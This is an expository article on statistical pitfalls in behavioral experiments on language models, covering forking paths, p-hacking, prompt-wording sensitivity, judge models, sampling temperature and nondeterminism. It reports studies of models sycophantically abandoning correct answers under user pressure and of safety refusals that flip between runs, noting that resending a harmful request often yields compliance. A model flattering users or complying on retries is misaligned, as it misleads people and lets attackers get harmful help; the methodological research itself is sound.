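# Preregistration and factorial design in experiments on language model behavior

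## Behavioral experiments on language models and the problem of forking paths

In a behavioral experiment on a language model, the researcher varies the model's input and tests whether the output changes. Researchers use such experiments to learn when models refuse requests, flatter users, deceive them or help them cause harm. The method comes largely from psychology, and so does its main statistical problem. A researcher who can run and analyze a study in many reasonable ways will often find an apparent effect in one of them, even when no real effect exists. Psychologists responded with preregistration, a time-stamped public record of hypotheses, methods and analyses that the researcher makes before collecting data. Factorial design, an older tool that also addresses this problem, tests combinations of conditions instead of changing one condition at a time.

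### One question, many experiments

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether social pressure makes language models more sycophantic, i.e. more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Eight current models each answered 200 questions. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a different answer (or an opinion, if the question had no correct answer) in three further messages. In the control condition, the user only repeated the claim. In twelve other conditions, the user put a sentence before the claim, such as an appeal to popularity ("Everyone I've asked agrees"), a claim of expertise or an expression of despair. Two judge models (language models that score the outputs of the model under study) then labeled every reply.

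Each step involved a choice that another competent researcher could have made differently. The first was how to define sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors. Almost all the experts thought sycophancy was a serious problem, but the reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Changing the definition can reverse a finding. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one that measures social validation.

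The measured effect also depends on the prompt and the control condition. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. A researcher whose control is silence will count the first figure as part of the effect of social pressure, while one whose control is "Are you sure?" will subtract it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses two baselines for this reason, one with no extra sentence and one with a neutral remark from the user. The number of messages can also change the result. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, appeals to authority worked better than appeals to social consensus when the pressure came in a single message, but worse when it came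 over several.

The choice of questions is also part of the prompt, and it mattered most in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Models ended up adopting the answer they were pushed toward in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, and endorsed the user's preference in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices.

The researcher must also pick a model, preferably a dated, fixed snapshot. Many current models let the user set how long they reason before answering. On hard logic puzzles, GPT-5.6-Luna adopted the wrong answer in 12.5% of conversations with reasoning off and in none at maximum reasoning. The researcher must also choose how many outputs to collect and which sampling settings to use, such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choice of each next token (roughly, a word or part of a word). Yang and colleagues left the sampling settings at each provider's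 default, though they could have fixed the temperature. They ran each question once per condition on each model, but running fewer questions ten times each would have been just as easy to defend.

Scoring is among the choices that can change a result most. The 12.5% figure for GPT-5.6-Luna counts concessions only in the last reply of each conversation. Counting a concession in any of the three replies under pressure raises it to 59.8%. Exclusions also matter. Yang and colleagues dropped conversations in which the model's first reply already gave the answer the user was about to push, or in which the judges disagreed. For this model and these puzzles, that removed 44 of 156 conversations. Both exclusion rules are sensible, but other rules would be too.

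The last choice is the statistical test, including what to compare. Across all models and questions, adoption was 15.0% under plain repetition and 17.4% under the appeal to popularity, so social pressure seems to raise sycophancy slightly. But the appeal to popularity was one of eight conditions that used a logical fallacy, and adoption across those eight was 12.9%. A researcher who pooled them would conclude that this kind of pressure lowers sycophancy slightly. Yang and colleagues published the rate for every condition, so readers can see both results.

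One complete set of such choices is called a specification. The experiment above requires choosing a prompt, model, sampling settings, number of outputs, scoring method, exclusions and test. With only three defensible options for each of these seven choices, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications. A typical paper reports a handful, and readers often cannot tell which ones. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers in a neighboring field and found that about 70% printed their prompts word for word, but only 16% gave the exact version of the model.

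### P-values and false positives

The usual guard against mistaking chance for an effect is the p-value. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were in fact no effect. Take the gap between 17.4% and 15.0%, which rests on about 1,430 conversations in each condition. If the appeal to popularity made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would still turn up in about 8% of such experiments, so p ≈ 0.08. (This simple calculation treats all the conversations as independent, which they are not, since the same questions recur across models.)

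A p-value is not the probability that the result is due to chance. That probability also depends on how plausible the effect was to begin with, which the p-value calculation leaves out. The confusion is common. Gelman (2014), in *I didn’t say that! Part 2*, disowned a sentence that made this mistake in a magazine's edited version of one of his papers.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and the popularity result is above that threshold. However, a researcher who expected social pressure to increase sycophancy could argue for counting only gaps in that direction. This would halve the p-value to about 0.04, making the result significant with the same data.

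A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. At the 5% level, one test of a nonexistent effect produces a false positive 5% of the time and avoids one 95% of the time. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the probability that all of them avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance first exceeds 50% at 14 tests.

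These figures assume that the tests are independent, but in practice they usually aren't. Two scoring rules applied to the same replies will mostly agree, so a false positive under one will often be a false positive under the other. False positives therefore cluster in the same experiments, and fewer experiments contain at least one. If the 20 tests were perfect copies of each other, the figure would fall to 5%. Comparing each of Yang and colleagues' twelve framings with plain repetition would give a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the comparisons were independent. The true figure is lower because all twelve comparisons share one control group and one set of questions.

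P-hacking is running or adjusting analyses until one is significant, then reporting that one. A related practice is hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing. For example, a researcher might try twelve framings with no particular expectation, notice that the popularity framing scored highest, and write an introduction explaining why theories of human conformity predict this result. The reader then mistakes a pattern found in the data for a prediction that the data confirmed.

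### How much a few liberties cost

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices about data collection, scoring and analysis that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. They measured how these choices affect the rate of false positives by simulating 15,000 samples for each of several scenarios. The basic experiment had two conditions with 20 observations each, all drawn from the same distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. They then simulated a researcher who exploited four common degrees of freedom. The table lists each one with a rough counterpart in an experiment on a language model.

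| Liberty | False positives at the 5% level | Counterpart with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Score the last reply, any reply, or a mix |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% | Sample more outputs |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% | Do the same with question type |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | Try three pressure wordings |
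| The first two liberties together | 14.4% | |
| The first three together | 30.9% | |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

The false-positive rate in the first row is below the 14.3% that three independent tests would give, because the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 and the third test used their average. The increase in the second row is small because the researcher tests the data only twice. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after every further observation and stops at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time. This matters for experiments on language models because researchers can add outputs just by leaving a script running.

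Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and according to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Everything in the report was true, but it omitted that the experiment had included 34 students and a third song, that the experimenters had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and that they had collected a dozen or so measures and used one, the age of each student's father, as a control. Without that control, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

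### Forking paths without fishing

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that honest researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem. A test T(y; φ) depends on the data y and on the choices φ of coding, exclusion and comparison. A researcher who preregisters settles φ in advance. One who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), which they choose after seeing the data and would have chosen differently had the data come out differently.

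Running only one test can still inflate the false positive rate if the researcher chooses the test after seeing the data. Suppose the sycophancy researcher has two sets of questions, one on facts and one on opinions, and pressure has no effect on either. The researcher sees a larger gap for opinions, reasons that social pressure should matter most where there is no correct answer, and tests only the opinions. Had the gap been larger for facts, the researcher would have tested only the facts, reasoning that only factual questions can show a model abandoning an answer it had right. The researcher believes the argument for the chosen test, but the result will be significant if either gap would have been, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time rather than 5%. With six sets of questions to choose from, the rate would be 26%.

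Gelman and Loken argue that having a hypothesis before seeing the data does not solve the problem of forking paths, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. They discuss a study by Beall and Tracy which reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test exactly that, on the basis of earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. A second study in the same journal and year, built on a similar idea, compared different days of the menstrual cycle and reported a difference between single and married women instead of an overall effect.

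Analyses that researchers never ran still matter, because a p-value depends on data that never occurred and cannot be computed without knowing how the researchers would have analyzed those data. Gelman and Loken accept that multiplicity matters little where effects and samples are large and measurement is precise. This seems true of the largest gap in the sycophancy experiment, between 1.3% on facts and 77.0% on personal choices, which no plausible choice of test will erase. But a different analysis could remove the 2.4-point gap between popularity and plain repetition.

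### Why language models make it worse

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 degrees of freedom in such experiments, from the choice of model to the reporting of pilot studies. Many are familiar from psychology, such as dropping outliers or choosing among outcome measures. Others are new, such as allowing a model more tokens or turns in one condition than in another, moving an instruction from the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to the user's message, changing which tools the model may call, or deciding whether to resend a request after a refusal.

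According to Vaccaro, experiments on language model behavior are unusual in being both cheap and flexible. Experiments on people also leave researchers many choices, but recruiting and paying participants and passing ethics review limit how many versions anyone can try. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. An experiment on a model's behavior takes seconds and costs cents per run, with choices as open as those in psychology. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone with access to a released model can run an analysis, inspect it, revise it and run it again at once. Vaccaro demonstrates the problem by testing one effect under 2,430 specifications, with results ranging from clearly negative to strongly positive, and proposes a registration template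 in response.

Researchers can also select results without a statistical test, by reporting only the most striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers noted down the most impressive signs their animals made, without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. Their claims collapsed when one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every interaction with a chimpanzee and counted the signs. Similarly, nobody can tell how often a striking transcript picked from thousands of model outputs would occur by chance without seeing the other outputs.

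Machine-learning researchers usually reply that they can publish the code and let others rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that this secures reproducibility, which means that the same pipeline gives the same numbers, but not credibility, which means that the numbers reflect a stable phenomenon rather than a specification that someone tuned until it worked. Published code doesn't show which prompts, models and scoring rules were tried before the final version. Simmons and colleagues made a similar objection in 2011, arguing that if a journal lets authors leave a condition out of the article, they can leave it out of the posted data too.

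Rerunning an experiment is still more useful with language models than in psychology. If the popularity result were a fluke of sampling, fresh conversations under the same specification would probably reveal it, at a lower cost than most psychologists could manage. But repetition cannot show whether a real effect is narrow. With enough outputs, even a tiny difference becomes significant and will recur in every rerun, although it may be specific to one wording, one model or one way of scoring. A million new conversations could establish how Yang and colleagues' popularity sentences affect their eight models on their 200 questions, but not whether other appeals to popular opinion would have the same effect.

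## How prompt wording and answer format change results

A prompt in a behavioral experiment contains the treatment, which is the part whose effect the researcher wants to measure, and incidental details that the researcher had to choose but could have chosen differently. In Yang and colleagues' popularity condition, the treatment is the information that other people agree with the user. The incidental details include the exact wording of that information, the order and labels of any answer options, the separators between sections, and whether an instruction appears in the system message or the user's message. A general claim about social pressure implies that the effect will persist when all of these details change.

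### When an incidental change alters the treatment

Some wording changes that look incidental alter the treatment. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track what a character in a story believes. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of inside it. The character can see an object on a box, so the edit changes what the character knows and therefore the correct answer. A researcher who treated the edit as a rewording would wrongly count a model that kept its old answer as robust.

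In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present a benchmark that tests whether judge models give the same verdict when only the wording of the instruction changes. They report that in the first version, which they withdrew, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that understood both templates perfectly looked inconsistent. The rebuilt benchmark automatically checks that paired templates use the same answer labels in the same direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot prove that two instructions call for the same judgment.

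*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that small open-weight models decline some harmless requests because of a single word, and recommends that safety evaluations control for vocabulary. Otherwise, a difference in refusals between two topics may be due to the words people use for them rather than the topics themselves.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and swapped synonyms as tests of whether a prompt gives stable results, but it treats a fully rephrased prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation.

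### Early measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt by varying separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and computed the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

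The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two researchers using different formats could have run sound tests and published opposite conclusions.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested five prompting techniques that were supposed to have an effect. They used six models and 750 reasoning problems that they had checked by hand. The instruction "Let's think step by step", which an earlier study had credited with an average gain of about 36%, made no difference on average. Telling the model to act as an expert and adding emotional appeals each raised accuracy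 by about 1%, which was not significant. Repeating the task helped only the two Llama 3 models. These failures do not prove that the original results were false, because the models and problems were different. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, which could explain why the instruction made no difference, but it also had no effect on GPT-3.5, which often did not reason that way unprompted.

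The study of emotional appeals tested 11 phrases, such as "This is very important to my career", and its headline result was a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the study had emphasized the best-performing phrase. In its data, the average improvement over all the phrases was 4.4% on one group of tasks and 2.6% across all tasks.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

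Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Some scoring methods compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without using its written answer, as Sclar and colleagues did for their main results. Others search the output for an exact string. Both can mark a right answer wrong because of its form.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the outputs by the usual rules and also with a judge model that saw the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the templates'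 rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the usual scorer already recognizes equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

This is strong evidence that average accuracy is stable, but individual answers were less so. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on the least stable benchmark to 88% on the most stable. For the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the model was right, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Random sampling does not explain these changes, because the models always gave their most probable output.

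For a benchmark average, it is enough that errors cancel out. But many behavioral experiments have no correct answer to show the judge, so judges can disagree. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that scores for refusing harmless requests correlated almost perfectly between judges (r = 0.990), while scores for complying with harmful ones correlated much less (r = 0.356).

The wording of a judge model's own prompt can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two wordings of the instruction, and ran each wording twice. They subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. For example, if a judge repeated its verdict on 97% of items under the same wording and gave the same verdict under both wordings on 90%, rewording lowered agreement by seven percentage points. Rewording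 reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated summaries from one to five. However, two of the paper's four claims did not hold in an analysis that allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

Researchers cannot rely on any one wording to be best. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), no paraphrase of the judge's instruction was best across datasets, and paraphrases closer in meaning did not give more stable scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the format of the judge's prompt moved agreement by more than five points for one pairing of judge and model, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. With another pairing, the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. More runs do not remove the problem, since in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the majority verdict over 20 trials still depended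 on the wording for several of ten questions.

### Moral judgments

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reexamined Takemoto's experiment, which asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Takemoto inferred the models' moral preferences from their choices. Oh and Demberg reproduced the results for LLaMA-2-7B almost exactly. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

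The model tended to choose one label regardless of what it described. The scenarios were also unbalanced, because choosing Case 1 favored the larger group, the older people or the men about three times as often as choosing Case 2 did. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer larger groups, older people and men. Counterbalancing removes this error by putting each attribute in each position equally often.

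With balanced scenarios, some smaller models showed almost no preferences. LLaMA-3.1-70B fairly consistently chose to save more people and to save humans over pets, but only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. Some of those versions arguably changed the question. One was about which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, and another included an instruction never to begin with "I", meant to stop the model from declining to choose. The changes in answers also include any variation that would have occurred if an identical prompt had been repeated.

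*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that a model can disagree with itself enough to matter. The researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assign blame in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 8.3% |
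| Trivial edit to the story | 7.5% |
| Added cue meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or answer options | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the prompt changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. But moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, even though GPT-4.1 was more consistent than Claude when the prompt stayed the same.

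The last three rows are not strictly comparable with the others. They come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so that sample contains fewer clear-cut cases, whose verdicts rarely flip. The last row also depends on another model's classification of free-form advice, and two human annotators who classified such advice agreed only 66% of the time.

Retelling a story in the third person preserves the events, but the model is no longer addressing one of the people involved. That change may be incidental to some research questions, but in a study of sycophancy it would be a treatment.

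### Classifying text with a codebook

Surface changes mattered much less in *Much Ado about Prompting*, a classification study by Çelebi and Penczynski (2026). They gave models the codebooks that economists had written for human annotators and asked them to classify messages from experiments as promises or by level of strategic reasoning. In about 703,000 calls to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models, they varied how much of the codebook the prompt contained and, separately, its format, framing and wording.

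The information in the prompt made the biggest difference. On one strategic-reasoning task, GPT 5.4 agreed with the human annotators on 47.4% of messages when it had only a one-line instruction, and on 81.3% with the full codebook. With the full codebook, changing the format significantly affected GPT 5.4's results in only one of 12 comparisons. Translating the prompt into another language and back changed accuracy by less than a point in all four models. With one-line instructions, format affected the results of the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in half of the comparisons, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

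The "framing" conditions in this study included a supposedly incidental sentence that gave the model information by naming the game the messages came from. This raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by up to 3.6 points even with the full codebook. Telling the model that it was a behavioral economist had no significant effect when the full codebook was present.

Two features of the design favor a finding of stability. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which both human annotators agreed, which removes many ambiguous cases, the kind that produced most of the flips in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. Their statistical test also detects only whether one prompt is right more often than another, so two prompts that produce different answers on many messages will pass as equivalent if they are right equally often.

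These studies suggest that wording matters less when the model is more capable, the instructions are more detailed and the cases are clearer. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that researchers should put their effort into better codebooks. Most behavioral experiments cannot do this, because telling the model when to refuse, or how to respond to social pressure, would test how well it follows instructions instead of what it does without them.

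### Repairing a prompt until it works

Researchers usually revise their prompts. Suppose a researcher expects that a claim of expertise will make a model more sycophantic. The first wording has no effect, and the transcripts show responses that treat the claim as a joke, so the researcher makes it more serious. The second wording fails because the model's responses ask for the user's field, so the researcher adds a field. The third wording produces the effect, and the researcher stops. Each revision fixed a real flaw, but the researcher looked for flaws only when the expected effect was missing. The third wording may also have a flaw, such as a phrase that reads like an order to agree.

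Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one, and notes that this need not involve misconduct. If none of the prompts has a real effect, each test has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant result in the predicted direction. If each test also uses fresh outputs, the chance that at least one of the fifteen gives such a result is 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32%.

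Repeatedly revising a prompt can also select an effect that is real but specific to one wording, and rerunning the same prompt would not reveal this. Suppose the true effect of social pressure averages zero across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 4 points between wordings. If the effects are normally distributed, the largest true effect among fifteen wordings will be about 7 points on average.

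Lin recommends that researchers who use a model as a classifier refine the prompt on one set of data and confirm its performance on another. This is enough when the claim is only about that prompt. To support a claim about social pressure, the researcher also needs to test new wordings that played no part in the tuning. It helps to decide in advance what counts as a flaw and to check every wording for it, including those that produce the expected result. Vaccaro's registration template also includes questions about how many versions of the prompt the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

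### One prompt, a sample of prompts or the worst prompt

Fixing one prompt before collecting data prevents this kind of selection, but the result then applies only to that prompt. This is enough when people will use the exact prompt, as with a classifier or a company's system message. A general claim about social pressure needs evidence from more than one prompt, even if the treatment and control share all their incidental text, because that text may strengthen or weaken the treatment's effect.

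To claim that a treatment works across wordings, a researcher can draw prompts from a set defined in advance and average the results. Sclar and colleagues' grammar defines such a set precisely, so anyone can draw new formats from it. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their prompts, which is easier but leaves the set vague, since one model's paraphrases may be more alike than those of different people would be. The claim extends only to the set sampled. For example, varying the separators in a prompt doesn't test whether synonyms change the results, and a claim about appeals to popularity requires a sample of such appeals.

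Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of results, and in safety research the worst result often matters most. A single wording that gets dangerous help from a model proves that the model can give such help, but not how often it will. If none of the tested wordings gets dangerous help, an attacker may still find one that does.

Choosing the worst result from several wordings also tends to exaggerate how badly the model does, because chance alone makes some scores lower than others. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests under each of ten wordings, and the researcher tests each wording on 100 requests. The lowest of the ten measured refusal rates will average about 85%, even though the wordings do not differ. The researcher should therefore test the worst wording again on new requests and report both figures.

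## Sampling temperature and differences between repeated runs

Even when a researcher fixes every word of a prompt, a model may refuse on one run and comply on the next. A language model computes a score for every token it could produce next, and software then draws one token at random, favoring those with high scores. The temperature T controls how strongly it favors them. The probability of token i is

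pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score, or logit, of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every token j in the model's vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates the probability on the top token. The formula has no value at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding.

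### What a greedy run can hide

Suppose a model can begin its response to a prompt with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts compliance, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 1. At temperature T, the probability of compliance is 1 / (1 + exp(1/T)), which is 27% at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5 and approaches 0% as T approaches 0. A researcher who tests the prompt once at temperature 0 will record a refusal. But if the public version of the model runs at T = 1, it will comply for more than a quarter of the users who send this prompt.

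Greedy decoding can also distort the effect of a treatment. The table gives the probability of compliance for four sizes of refusal's lead.

| Refusal's lead in logits | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 45.0% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 100% |

A treatment that cuts the non-compliant answer's lead over the compliant one from 3 logits to 1 raises compliance by 22 points at T = 1 but has no visible effect at T = 0. A much weaker treatment, which moves the lead from 0.1 to −0.1, raises compliance by only 5 points at T = 1 but from 0% to 100% at T = 0.

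### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often safety refusals change. Each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

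| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Qwen 3 8B refused most often (92.5% of replies) and Gemma least often (78.5%), but a high refusal rate does not imply consistent refusals. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label, though some of these changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. The average fell to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal.

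Raising the temperature did not raise average compliance, which was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be too incoherent to help with the request. Another possible explanation is that a higher temperature makes compliance less likely where the model favors it. If the logit for compliance is one higher than the logit for refusal, the formula gives a fall in the probability of compliance from 100% at T = 0 to 73% at T = 1.

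For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how well one reply predicts the majority label of all five replies at the same temperature. The two agreed on 98.7% of requests at T = 0 and on 90.3% at T = 1, and Larsen concludes that one run is enough with greedy decoding. But the agreement at T = 0 shows only that a greedy run predicts other greedy runs, not what users will get at a higher temperature. A majority label can also hide occasional compliance, since a request that gets compliance 27% of the time will usually have a majority of refusals. An attacker who can resend a request needs only one success. In 454 of the 3,504 pairs of model and request, at least one reply fully complied, and for those pairs the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two.

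### Why outputs still differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet 5–12% of the requests in Larsen's experiment changed label at temperature 0. The wording of the replies changed more often. Llama's five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. The judge's sampling settings are therefore part of the specification too.

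Repeated runs of hosted models can also differ at temperature 0. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked four models to find the faulty lines in computer programs, and repeated calls with the same prompt at that setting sometimes returned different lines.

The main technical account of the cause is Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), which starts with rounding. Computing a logit takes a huge number of additions, and their order can change the total because computers store the numbers with a limited number of significant digits. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

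He shows that the order does not vary because of a graphics processor (GPU) working in parallel and adding partial results as they finish, though many people assume this is the cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and the computation that produces a model's logits normally has no step whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

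Two runs of the same prompt can differ even under greedy decoding, because the number of requests that the server processes together varies. Servers group requests from many users into batches to save time, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. One user's logits therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which that user cannot see or control. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the logits can make greedy decoding pick the other one. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two replies diverge.

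Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Batch-invariant serving prevents these differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical. It is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model. Because it requires control of the server, researchers can use it with open-weight models they run themselves, but not with hosted models unless the host adopts it. Changing the GPU or the software version can still change the output. Making greedy runs repeatable also does not make them a better guide to what the model does at T = 1.

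Expert routing is another possible source of variation. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A rounding difference could change which experts a token goes to, and a server that limits how many tokens each expert handles could make the choice depend on other users' requests. He's test used Qwen3-235B, which is a mixture of experts, so routing caused no variation there once the order of additions was fixed. Other hosts may route tokens differently.

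### How repeated runs change a comparison

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how much overall benchmark scores vary between runs in *ReasonBENCH*. They tested ten reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, from direct answers to searches through possible solutions, and separately compared 12 models with the same prompts. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. In the main experiments, they ran each configuration 30 times without fixed seeds, because most providers do not offer them.

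On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its closest competitor in 88%. A researcher who ran each strategy once would often have ranked them wrongly.

In *ReasonBENCH*, scores varied about as much at T = 0 as at T = 0.7, and in some cases more. This seems to conflict with Larsen's results because the two experiments measured different things. Larsen counted changed labels on single replies, while the temperature test in *ReasonBENCH* used strategies that make many calls in sequence, where one small early difference can change all the later calls. Some strategies also include random choices. Potatmitis and colleagues list these choices, batching, and expert routing as possible causes of the variation but did not test them separately.

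They also divided up the variance in scores on individual questions. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%, but this probably understates how much repetition matters, because it covers only shifts that raise or lower a whole run's scores. About a quarter of the variance remained after accounting for the task, the system, the question and how each system did on each question. Much of this is probably the same system getting the same question right on one run and wrong on another. These changes, like those between prompt templates, partly cancel in an average but still matter for any single request.

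### Models without a temperature setting

Researchers often cannot choose the temperature, because many models that reason before answering reject or ignore the setting. GPT-5 nano, for example, returned an error for a temperature of 0.1 because it allows only the default of 1, according to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

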